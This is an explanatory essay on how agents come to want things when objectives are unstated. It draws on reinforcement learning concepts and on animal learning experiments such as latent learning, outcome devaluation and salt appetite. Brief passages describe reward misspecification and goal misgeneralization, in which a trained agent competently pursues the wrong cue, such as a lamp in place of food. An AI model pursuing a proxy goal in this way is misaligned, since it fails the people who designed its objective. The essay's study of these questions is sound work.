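# How agents learn what to want in environments with unstated objectives

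## What does it mean for an objective to be unstated?

Animals and computer programs often have to act when nobody has told them what to achieve. A rat in an unfamiliar maze gets no instructions, and neither does a program playing a new video game without the rulebook. Many such agents still come to pursue something, and psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have tried to explain why they pursue one thing and not another.

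An objective is what counts as success for a designer or experimenter, or in a task. It is unstated if it exists but nobody has described it to the agent. To the agent, this can look much the same as having no objective at all, or as receiving rewards that fit the objective but fit other aims equally well. Most of the vocabulary for distinguishing these situations comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

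### Agent, environment and reward

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a loop between an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives the current state, a description of its situation that includes everything about the past that matters for the future, and picks an action. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, a single number. Anything the agent cannot change at will counts as environment, including a rat's muscles, a robot's motors and the mechanism that computes the reward, so the boundary between agent and environment is usually not the surface of the body.

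A T-maze, which has only one fork, is enough to show how this works. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts that the psychologist Clark Hull liked to study learning in very simple set-ups such as this one. The agent starts at S, at the foot of the stem, and can only go forward to the junction J. It then turns into the left arm L or the right arm R, where the run ends. A lamp stands in the right arm, visible from the junction. Food may later appear in that arm too, out of sight until the agent gets there.

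A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. In this maze the only real choice is the turn at J. To compare policies, Sutton and Barto add up the rewards that follow a given step *t*, counting later ones for less. The result is the discounted return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts, and as it approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts there and follows that policy.

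Suppose food in R gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent that always turns right gets 0 on reaching J and 1 on reaching R, so the value of J is 1 and the value of S is 0.9. If the agent tosses a fair coin at the junction, the value of J falls to 0.5 and the value of S falls to 0.45.

### Objective, reward and goal

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning has traditionally tied the word "goal" to maximizing return, and argues that this is too narrow for comparing curious people with curious machines. It helps to distinguish three terms. The objective belongs to the designer or the task. The reward is the signal that strengthens behaviour during learning, such as a number for a program or food or water for a rat. The goal is the outcome that the agent itself steers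 towards.

An exercise in Sutton and Barto shows how a reward can fail to express the designer's objective. A designer gives a maze-running robot a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 at every other step, and adds up the rewards without discounting. After a while the robot shows no improvement, because every escape gives a total reward of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. The designer wanted the robot to escape quickly but never included speed in the reward. A reward of −1 for each step before escape, which the chapter describes as common practice, would fix this.

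*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses separate functions for the designer's true preferences and the proxy reward that the agent optimizes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer writes it with certain training situations in mind, so it gives information about what the designer wants in those situations but may mislead in situations the designer never considered.

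Some objectives will not fit into a reward at all. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing an expected sum of rewards, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what this requires. They describe what somebody wants as a ranking of possible histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles over them. They then prove that a reward computed from the latest observation and action can reproduce the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions. Four are the classical conditions of expected-utility theory:

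- the ranking covers every pair of options;
- it contains no cycles;
- it stays the same when both options carry an equal chance of some third one;
- for any option between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

The fifth condition concerns time. Adding the same experience to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, the discount for that experience. A designer who finds justice and mercy incomparable fails the first condition, so no reward of this kind will express what that designer wants.

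An agent's goal can also differ from its reward because reward acts on the policy during training, making some actions more likely in some states, and the trained agent may or may not try to obtain it. In a set of slides on what reward might correspond to in people, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on the concept. Reward should be simple enough to match an innate learning signal, but it should also be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve. One thing may not be able to meet both demands. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* proposes a practical test in which the agent chooses between getting the reward for eating pizza without eating any, and eating pizza without getting the reward. An agent counts as a "reward optimizer" only if it earns plenty of reward and reliably makes choices of the first kind.

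Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew almost the same three-way distinction. According to Analytics India Magazine, they separate the "ideal specification" (the wishes), the "design specification" (the blueprint) and the "revealed specification" (the behaviour). Only the last term doesn't match closely, because the same behaviour can serve several goals.

### How a goal shows itself

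A single right turn at J reveals very little about what a rat wants. Rodents tend to alternate between the arms of a maze even without training or reward, so the rat may have turned right only because it turned left on the previous run. To learn what the rat wants, an experimenter has to change the circumstances and see what it still works for.

Suppose the rat has turned right on fifty runs in a row, with food and lamp both in R. If we move the lamp to L, a rat that was heading for the light goes left. A rat that was heading for R still goes right, and so does one that has merely learned to turn right. We can tell these two apart by having the rat approach the junction from the opposite side of the crossbar. A right turn now leads into L, so only the rat that was heading for R ends up in R.

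This problem arose in a real maze in a well-known experiment of the 1940s. The psychologist Edward Tolman and colleagues trained rats to run along a winding path to a reward, then tested whether they would take a shortcut. The only light in the room was a desk lamp behind the reward, as *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* describes, so a rat heading for the reward was also heading for the lamp. *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* reports a virtual version for human participants in which the light shifted between training and test for one group.

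*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. In the paper's main example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the odds on the cheese were reversed and the mouse found out, a mouse that wants cheese would go left instead.

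Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer learns and so cannot adapt when its actions start to have different effects. They accept this awkward consequence. The lamp test is less demanding, because a finished policy can still respond to a lamp it sees, and its response is evidence of what training has made it steer towards.

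Failures are harder to interpret than successes, since a rat that never reaches the food may not want it or may be unable to find it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list this among the reasons nobody yet has a reliable method for attributing goals to AI agents. They had a language model move through small text grids towards a goal square named in its instructions. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square on every run. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key on 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. The key therefore influenced where the model went, which grids with the door in place could not have shown. It would be a stretch to say that the model wanted keys, though, since it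 reached the square on 98.9% of those runs.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out that a mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any piece, or only an end to its hunger. Each new test of the mouse's behavior rules out some descriptions of its goal but leaves more specific ones undecided. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be independent of how the observer chooses to model the agent. That seems right, but someone who only needs to know whether a rat will follow a lamp can find out by moving the lamp.

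The more practical limit is on predicting what an agent will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well past behaviour can support such predictions, even assuming that a world model guides the agent. A claim about an agent's goal is safest within the range of environmental changes that have been tested.

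### Hidden objectives, absent objectives and ambiguous rewards

Suppose the T-maze has no food in it and the experimenter has privately decided that reaching R counts as success, so the objective is hidden. The agent can learn by exploring that S leads to J, that J leads to both arms, and that R contains a lamp. It can also treat the lamp as a clue to the objective, because people seldom light one arm of a maze for no reason. Its guess about the objective can be right or wrong, but even guessing correctly is not the same as wanting to reach R. The agent will act on a correct guess only if it already has some inclination to do what experimenters have in mind.

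Now suppose the experimenter has not chosen an objective. The agent can learn the same facts about the maze, but the lamp is no longer a clue, because there is no hidden objective to discover. Any target the agent has must come from its own make-up. It might prefer whichever arm it has visited least, or it might stay at J because both arms are within reach from there. Neither choice would be a mistake in the way a wrong guess about a hidden objective is. At most, one of them might leave the agent better prepared if food turned up.

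With an ambiguous reward, the experimenter does provide a correct signal. Food lies in R on every training run, next to the lamp. The agent can learn the layout and where the food is, but it could come to want the food, the light, or that particular arm, or it could acquire a habit of turning right. All of these produce the same runs and the same return of 0.9 from S, so the rewards alone do not favour any of them. The difference appears only when something moves. A light-seeking agent may then run competently to an arm with no food, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

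The boundaries are not always sharp. A laboratory maze may have no objective until the experimenter puts food in it. Even before then, a hungry rat already wants to eat, so "no objective" describes the experimenter's intentions rather than the rat's preferences.

### Knowing the way and having somewhere to go

The agent's knowledge of the maze can be identical in all of these situations. Forward from S leads to J, left from J leads to L, and right from J leads to R. These three facts make up a world model, the agent's internal knowledge of what follows from which action. The agent can use them to reach either arm, but which arm it tries to reach depends on its goal. Two agents with the same world model may therefore run to opposite ends of the crossbar, and an agent that wants to be in R but has no world model can only guess which way to turn at the junction.

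The same division appears in the mathematics. Sutton and Barto describe an environment by the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. Summing over the rewards leaves only the probabilities of the next states. These fully describe how the maze works but not what is good in it, so nobody can calculate the value of J from the layout until somebody specifies the rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use this division to separate what a trained agent can do from what it pursues. Its capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and its goals to understanding the reward function.

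Researchers studying animal behaviour reached a similar division through experiments. In *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014) define goal-directed action as combining knowledge of what an action causes with the value of the outcome. They argue that either kind of information can be impaired, and so can the ability to combine them. An animal can also acquire the two at different times. In latent learning, a rat learns the way to both arms of a maze while neither holds anything it wants, and only later gets a reason to prefer one.

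## What do animals learn before any reward is available?

Hugh Blodgett published the first well-known latent learning experiment in 1929. He ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of six units, each with a correct path and a blind alley. One group found food in the box at the end on every run. A second group found food there only from the seventh day on, and a third only from the third day on. Rats that found no food in the maze ate later in their home cages.

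Blodgett counted an error whenever a rat entered a blind alley. The errors hardly fell while the box was empty. A rat that first found food on day seven had already made that day's errors, so the food could not affect its errors until day eight, when they dropped steeply. One meal could teach a rat little about six junctions, and Blodgett concluded that the rats had learned a good deal of the maze while the box was still empty.

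Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a longer maze of 14 units and three groups of hungry rats. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third, the late-fed group, found food only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows the late-fed rats doing as well as the always-fed rats on day 12, after one fed run compared with eleven. *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory for particular events, reports that the late-fed rats later ran even faster than the always-fed ones.

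### A map or a set of habits

Tolman's best-known account of these results is his 1948 paper *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*. He argued that the rats had been building a map of the maze all along and began to use it once there was a reward at the end. The map held relations between places, such as which turn led to which corridor, and did not need to include instructions about which way to run.

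Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, traces this idea to Tolman's 1932 book, where Tolman proposed that animals link one stimulus to another. For example, an animal learns that turning right at this junction leads to that corridor, which leads to the next junction. A set of such links makes up an expectation about the surroundings, which the animal can use to reach food or escape danger. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman’s Cognitive Maps*, argues that later writers often misread Tolman's 1948 paper as the moment he gave up behaviourism, the programme of explaining psychology through observable behaviour. In Delmore's view, this reading projects later psychology onto the text and badly distorts it.

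Clark Hull held the main rival view. According to Hull, an animal learns links between stimuli and responses, such as a tendency to turn right on seeing a certain junction. A link grows stronger when the response leads to a reduction in some need, as eating reduces hunger. Goodman describes the tendency to perform a response as depending on two quantities, the strength of the habit and the strength of the drive. In his last version of the theory, Hull added a third, the incentive, which depends on how large the reward is. In simplified form:

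$$E = H \times D \times K$$

Here *E* is the tendency to respond, *H* the strength of the habit, *D* the drive and *K* the incentive.

The third quantity, incentive, lets the theory predict a sudden improvement without assuming that the rat has a map. Suppose ten runs to an empty box give the correct turns a habit strength of 0.6, and hunger sets the drive at 1. If getting out of the maze provides an incentive of only 0.1, the tendency to make the correct turns is 0.6 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the rat dawdles. A meal in the box raises the incentive to 1, so the tendency jumps to 0.6 on the next run, even though the rat has learned nothing new about the junctions.

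This explanation is respectable, but Hull had to revise his theory to support it. In his 1943 theory, small rewards could build only weak habits, which made a jump this large hard to explain. In the 1952 version, the size of the reward affected incentive instead of habit strength. Other stimulus-response theorists didn't need this revision. Edwin Guthrie held that a stimulus and a response become linked simply by occurring together, so learning in an empty box posed no special problem for his theory.

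The experiments with late-fed rats show that a rat's errors are a poor measure of what it has learned, which Tolman and the later Hull could both accept. People often conclude more than this from the results, which do not show whether the rats had learned a map or a set of turns.

### Were the rats really unrewarded?

Hull's explanation requires that the rats got some reward before the food arrived, and this could have come from several obvious sources. The never-fed rats in the Tolman and Honzik experiment improved a little, and *Tell me why* attributes this to the small reward of getting out of the maze. Lifting a rat out of the end box and returning it to its home cage rewards it for reaching that box. Exploring may also be rewarding in itself.

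One way to test the first suggestion is to change where the rat leaves the maze. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn that did this. One group of rats explored a maze on five consecutive days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the place where food would later be. A second group explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters took those rats out from wherever they were. Two more groups got used to being confined without exploring the maze, and the last group had no earlier exposure.

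When food arrived, the rats whose trials had ended at the future food site learned fastest. Leaving the maze may have rewarded them for going there, but they had also practised more complete journeys to it. The rats removed from arbitrary places came second, ahead of the rats that had not explored. Their removal could not have strengthened one route over the others. Getting used to being shut in doesn't explain their advantage either, because the groups that had only that experience did worse.

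The suggestion that exploration is its own reward is harder to rule out. An experimenter can remove the food and vary the exit, but cannot remove whatever reward comes from exploring while still letting the rat explore. If any experience that an animal seeks out counts as a reward, the claim that animals learn only with reward becomes nearly impossible to refute. But even if the rats found exploring satisfying, that satisfaction did not indicate where food would later be, and what they learned still helped them reach it.

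Earlier experience can also mislead an animal. In an experiment by Sutherland and Linggard, which Menezes and colleagues also describe, rats had to find a platform hidden underwater in a pool. Some had first experienced the platform in its correct position, some in a wrong position, and some had been in a different pool in another room. The rats that knew the correct position did best by far. Those that had learned a wrong position were at first slower than the rats new to the pool, but overtook them once they had found the right place. Their knowledge of the pool seems to have remained useful even though they had learned the wrong position. The platform is a refuge for a swimming rat, so this was not learning without any reward. In other experiments, animals that have repeatedly encountered a stimulus with no consequences are slower to learn later that it predicts something, an effect psychologists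 call latent inhibition.

### Changing what the animal needs

Tolman thought the best demonstration of latent learning had come from a laboratory on the other side of the debate. Kenneth Spence, an ally of Hull's, and Ronald Lippitt used a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. The rats had eaten and drunk their fill before each session, so they had little need for either. They made four runs a day for a week, two to each side, and after each run went back to a cage with other rats. Then Spence and Lippitt made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first test run, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty ones right.

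Small rewards are less of a problem for this design than for the late-fed groups. Going back to the cage rewarded both arms equally, so it could not explain why the hungry and thirsty rats went different ways. The rats must have learned something about what each arm contained. Stimulus-response theorists could reply that the rats had learned slight anticipatory movements, such as chewing in one arm and licking in the other, and that hunger or thirst later brought these out. But a rat that begins to chew on the way to food has learned something about where the food is, so this reply brings the two theories much closer together.

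In another experiment, published in 1946, Spence and Lippitt trained thirsty rats. Water again lay on one side, and some rats found food on the other. When the experimenters then made the rats hungry instead of thirsty, they kept going to the side where the water had been. They showed no sign of having learned where the food was, or at least of being able to use that knowledge. Tolman offered a possible explanation in 1948, proposing that very strong motivation produces narrow maps, limited to the path that matters at the time. A thirsty rat may therefore pay little attention to food. This is plausible, but it makes the map theory harder to test, because both success and failure can then count as evidence of a map, whether broad or narrow.

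By 1951 there were enough such experiments for Donald Thistlethwaite to write a critical review, in which he sorted them into four kinds. Blodgett's design introduced food after a series of unrewarded runs, and a related one let the animals explore freely beforehand. In the other two, food or water was present during training, but the animals were either satisfied or strongly needed something else. Thistlethwaite accepted latent learning as a real effect, though the results were least consistent when the animals strongly needed something else, as in the 1946 experiment.

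Textbooks tend to leave out this untidy record. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined how 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 treated the subject. He lists several persistent errors, including the claims that the experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioural theories could not explain the results, and that Tolman's map is the only explanation. He also objects to a caricature of B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, as a stimulus-response theorist who thought reinforcement necessary for learning. Jensen seems to be right about the logic, since the formula above shows that a theory without maps can accommodate the results from the late-fed rats.

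The independent evidence for maps is mixed as well. In the sunburst maze, the experiment with the lamp behind the reward, Tolman's rats appeared to take a shortcut they had never practised. Kim, in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, points out that several later studies failed to reproduce this, which few psychologists know. In another 1946 test, Tolman and colleagues released rats from opposite arms of a plus-shaped maze. Some rats always found food in the same place, while others always found it by making the same turn, so its location depended on where they started. The rats that had to learn a place did so much faster than those that had to learn a turn, and Tolman's group took this as evidence for maps.

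Other laboratories then found that rats sometimes learn the turn instead of the place. According to Goodman, which one they learn depends on the amount of training, what they can see around the maze, how emotionally aroused they are and other conditions. Rats can evidently learn both, using two structures deep in the brain: mainly the hippocampus for places and part of the striatum for turns. These plus-maze rats had food from the start, however, so the experiments show what rats can learn about a maze but not what they learn before any reward.

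### Unrewarded learning in the brain

Early experimenters could only infer what a rat had learned from what it did after the food arrived. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) looked for the learning directly in neural activity. They recorded from 20,547 to 89,577 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes sight, before and after training with and without rewards.

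Each mouse ran on a floating ball with its head held still, surrounded by screens showing a virtual corridor four metres long. One corridor's walls had a pattern taken from a photograph of leaves, for example, and another's had a pattern of circles. For the rewarded mice, a sound played at a random point in each corridor, and in one of the two corridors water became available after the sound. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation in the corridor with water. The unrewarded mice ran through the same corridors and heard the same sound, but they never received water and were not made thirsty. A control group saw simple stripes instead of the natural patterns.

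To measure how well a neuron distinguished the two corridors, Zhong and colleagues compared its average activity in each, relative to how much the activity varied:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)/2}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the neuron's average activity in the two corridors, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of that activity. A neuron counted as selective if $d'$ was at least 0.3 in either direction. For example, a neuron that averaged 1.3 in the leaf corridor and 1.0 in the circle corridor, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, would just qualify.

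After training, many more neurons became selective in a group of visual areas towards the middle of the brain. The increase was similar in mice with and without water rewards, and it did not appear in mice that had seen stripes. Most of the changes therefore also occurred in mice that had no task, although researchers have usually attributed such changes to learning a task because they tend to accompany improvement at it. The samples in this comparison were small, with four rewarded mice, nine unrewarded mice and three that saw stripes.

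Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had learned where things were along the corridor or what the walls looked like. They showed the mice a second stretch of the leaf photograph, with similar features in different places. Neurons that had fired in a certain order along the first leaf corridor did not repeat that order in the new one. But the overall pattern of activity still separated leaves from circles, so the neurons were responding to how the walls looked. With more exposure, the brain also came to separate the two leaf corridors from each other, even in the unrewarded mice, for which neither corridor had ever been better than the other.

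One signal did depend on reward. In visual areas towards the front of the brain, the rewarded mice developed a group of neurons that were active in the corridor with water until the water arrived. This activity began to build several seconds before the first lick and dropped after the sound, just as licking increased, so it did not simply reflect licking. When the mice first encountered the second leaf corridor, the signal was stronger on runs when they licked, and it faded there once they learned that this corridor had no water. The unrewarded mice had no comparable signal.

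This division within the visual cortex resembles the distinction between knowing how to reach a goal and having a goal. The match is inexact because the reward signal looks like an expectation of water, which is also knowledge and does not explain why the mouse wants to drink.

To test whether the unrewarded learning was useful, the researchers trained 23 other mice. Eleven first spent ten days running through unrewarded corridors with the natural patterns they would later see in the task. Seven spent the ten days running past stripes, and five had no such preparation. All 23 then trained for five days with water in one corridor. On the first day, the water came whether or not they licked.

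On the first day they had to lick for the water, the mice that knew the patterns told the corridors apart, and the other two groups did not. One mouse licked in both corridors at first, then stopped licking in the wrong one after about ten trials. All three groups did well by the end of the five days, so the unrewarded exposure sped up learning but gave no lasting advantage. Exposure to the stripes did not help, even though those mice had also become used to the ball, the screens and the running, so familiarity with the setup alone does not explain the faster learning.

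These mice were already thirsty before the exposure ended, and on its last two days they learned to drink from a spout after the corridors had disappeared from the screens. The water therefore could not have favoured one pattern over the other. A larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers recorded brain activity in one set of mice and measured faster learning in another. The experiment therefore does not directly show that the changes in the visual cortex caused the faster learning, though that is a reasonable inference.

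### Sounds and labyrinths

The advantage also appears in hearing. In *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning*, Schmid, Haziq and colleagues (2024) taught mice to go to a port on the left when a short sound rose in pitch and to one on the right when it fell. Some mice also heard about 3,600 such sounds a day in their home cages, where the sounds had no consequences. These mice learned the task faster, whether they heard the extra sounds before the main training or between sessions. After three more weeks of practice, the other mice had caught up.

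The main comparison covers only the faster learners. Schmid and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each group into fast and slow learners, although treating the mice without extra sounds as a single group fitted the data better. The slow learners showed a similar pattern, averaging 66.5% correct in the last four days without the extra sounds and 70.4% or 76.5% with them. But there were only nine slow learners, and the differences were not statistically significant. The result is more convincing alongside the findings from the mice in the corridors.

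Hearing a sound in a cage is also a much simpler experience than exploring a maze. The mice had no chance to learn what their actions led to, so they can't have acquired a world model in the sense of the T-maze example. They could learn how the sounds differed. When the task began, they could already tell the sounds apart and only had to connect them with a port. The corridor experiment is similar in this respect, since the mice could run forward or stop but had no route to choose.

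The 2021 study *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* is closer to the old maze experiments. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues let mice wander from a cage into a dark labyrinth of forking corridors with 64 dead ends. Half of the mice were thirsty and could find water at one dead end. They learned the route to it after only about ten drinks. The other mice had no such reward but still explored at length. Within their first few visits, mice could also run straight back to the entrance from deep inside.

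The study doesn't establish that the mice learned quickly because they had mapped the maze while exploring. Water was available from the start, so the thirsty mice had no separate period without reward. The study also found that simple local rules about which way to turn next, with no memory of places already visited, explained most of the exploration, so an animal can cover a maze thoroughly without knowing much about it. The direct runs home are better evidence of knowledge. They also show that the mice had something to want even when the labyrinth had no water, since they could go back to their cage.

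### Where the wanting came from

Together, the experiments provide strong evidence that animals learn about their surroundings without food or water as a reward. What they learn can considerably shorten later learning. The evidence is weaker that they learn without reward of any kind, and weaker still that they form a map as detailed as the one Tolman described.

Learning the layout of a maze also differs in the brain from learning where the food is. In *Dorsal hippocampus function in learning and expressing a spatial discrimination*, rats first explored a maze with no food in it. The experimenters then confined them in one arm with food and in another without. Earlier work had found that rats could learn from the exploration without a working dorsal hippocampus, the upper part of the hippocampus. They needed it to learn which arm had food, and to use either kind of knowledge later.

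Even the second lesson, about the food, doesn't make a rat want anything unless it is hungry. In Spence and Lippitt's first experiment, all the rats had found food on the left and water on the right, and the experimenters controlled which way a rat went by depriving it of one or the other. Tolman and Honzik's late-fed rats were hungry on all ten days that the box was empty, and the researchers made the mice in the corridors thirsty by restricting their water. A hungry animal may still have to learn the value of a particular food through incentive learning, but none of these experiments had to make a rat care about eating.

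The rats also had reasons to walk through the maze before there was food in it. They kept doing so for ten days, perhaps because the maze was new to them at first, or because they had to go through it to reach the home cage.

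## How do animals come to want one thing rather than another?

A need gives an animal a reason to act, but the animal may still have to learn what would meet the need. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe experiments in which rat pups that had gone without food did not seek it unless they had already eaten while hungry. The same was true of thirsty pups and water. The hungry adults in the maze experiments had presumably learned that food relieves hunger long before the experiments began.

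### Acting for an outcome or out of habit

A rat may press a lever because it wants food, or because pressing has become a habit in its cage. Pressing for food is goal-directed, because it depends on what the rat expects and wants at the time. Dolan and Dayan (2013) explain in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that past rewards create habits, which the animal follows whether or not it still wants the reward.

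Experimenters tell the two apart by lowering the value of the outcome after training, a method called outcome devaluation. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine did much to develop it. In the version that *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes, a rat learns in separate sessions that one lever gives food pellets and another gives sugar solution. It then has as much as it likes of either the pellets or the solution. Finally, it gets both levers together, with neither delivering anything. Rats typically press less on the lever that gave what they have just filled up on.

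The last stage has to be run without reward. If the levers still delivered pellets, a rat could discover by pressing that it no longer liked one kind. Without pellets, it has to combine what it remembers about each lever with how much it wants each food now. Having two levers also helps, because a rat that was merely full or sleepy would press both less. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, the rats had access to 15 grams of one kind of pellet for an hour and then spent ten minutes with the levers. Afterwards, the researchers offered them both kinds to check that they now preferred the one they hadn't just eaten.

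Long training can make rats fail this test, especially when there is only one action and one kind of food. They keep pressing the lever for food they no longer want, and people in a similar experiment did the same. Dolan and Dayan also report that damage to one part of a rat's striatum keeps its actions goal-directed despite long training, while damage to a neighbouring part makes habits appear early. The rat in the T-maze that has only learned to turn right is like an overtrained lever-presser, in that reward has shaped its behaviour without giving it a goal.

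### Finding out what a food is worth

Even a rat that acts to get an outcome may not know how valuable that outcome is to it now. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. He then made some of them hungry and tested all of them without giving any food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. Rats that had previously eaten the new food while hungry did adjust their pressing to their hunger.

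Rats learn how much a food is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state, a process called incentive learning. According to Burton and Balleine, rats that learned to press a lever for a food while hungry do not immediately slow down after a good meal. They first have to eat that food while full. In another experiment, hungry rats learned one action for pellets and another for sugar solution. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, they worked harder for the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Rats also learn this way during an hour of free eating, because they taste the food as their appetite for it fades.

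Surprisingly, a hungry rat has to learn that food is worth having. Burton and Balleine propose that a rat's memory of what an action produces is linked to hunger or thirst only through its emotional response to eating or drinking. The food or drink therefore keeps its old value until the rat has had that response in its new state. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, discuss a rival account by Daw, Niv and Dayan, in which the goal-directed system does calculate the new value, but its estimate is uncertain because the state is new. A habit therefore controls the rat's behavior until tasting the food removes the uncertainty.

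The rival account is somewhat hard to reconcile with the behavior of Balleine's hungry rats. Burton and Balleine maintain that hunger acts directly on habits, so if these rats had been pressing out of habit, hunger should have made them press more. On both accounts, tasting the food changes what the rat does.

### Salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a case in which no such taste was necessary. They squirted a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater into the mouths of twelve rats through a tube. Just before each squirt, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound. A second lever came out before squirts of sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite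 wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected drugs that mimic the effects of a severe lack of sodium. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory rats almost never run short of salt, so the state was new to them. The next day the levers appeared without any solution. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it came out, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, even though strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them keener on levers. Once their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

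Dayan and Berridge use this result to rule out one simple kind of learning. If a rat stored only a running score for each lever, based on how good or bad the consequences had been, the salt lever's score would have stayed negative until the rat had a better experience. The rats must instead have remembered that the lever predicted an intensely salty taste, and revalued that taste. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* does reproduce the reversal by letting the state of the body adjust a stored score. Dayan and Berridge reply that this describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it. The brain would also need to know which score to adjust, and that again requires knowing which lever predicts salt.

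So an animal can come to want something without ever having experienced it as good. This is compatible with incentive learning, because the two sets of experiments measured different behaviour. Balleine's rats had to perform an action that had produced food, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats approached a signal, even though approaching it had never got them anything. Robinson and Berridge note that, in other experiments, rats experiencing a salt appetite for the first time did not work for salt until they had tasted it again.

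An apparent exception is an experiment Dolan and Dayan describe, in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a sodium solution. When the rats later lacked salt, those that had worked for the sodium solution pressed more, although the lever now delivered nothing. But the lever had also become a signal for salt, so these rats may have been drawn to it rather than choosing to press it for what it would bring.

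Salt could also be a special case. Dayan and Berridge mention that animals without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, still respond differently to what they have learned about salt when they need it. This suggests that rats have a fairly primitive inborn link between lacking sodium and valuing a salty taste. The rat pups that did not look for food evidently had no equally ready link for hunger. So whether an animal has to learn what is valuable seems to depend on the need and on whether the animal is approaching a signal or choosing an action.

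### Value that spreads along a link

A signal can also gain value without ever being paired with an outcome. In 1939 the psychologist W. J. Brogden repeatedly presented dogs with a light and a sound together, when neither meant anything to them. He then paired one of them with a shock to the paw until the dogs lifted the leg at that signal alone. The dogs often lifted the leg at the other signal too, though it had never come with a shock. Dogs that had not experienced the light and the sound together hardly ever did.

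Psychologists call this sensory preconditioning. The dogs learned the link between light and sound before they had any use for it, much as rats learn the layout of an empty maze. When the shock later gave one of the two a value, the other acquired that value too.

Wanting can spread in the same way as the dread that Brogden's dogs learned. Robinson and Berridge cite a 1978 experiment by Fudim in which rats tasted an almond or banana flavour together with salt. When the rats later needed sodium, they drank more of the flavour that had been paired with salt. The earlier pairing and the new need for salt were enough to make them want that flavour. Burton and Balleine leave open whether links between neutral events can form without motivation, though an animal must at least notice both events.

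### A target fixed early in life

Soon after hatching, a gosling follows a conspicuous moving object, normally its mother, and within a day or so it stays close to that object and avoids others. It becomes attached even if the object gives it no food. This process is called imprinting, and the zoologist Konrad Lorenz made it famous in the 1930s with goslings that followed him instead of a goose.

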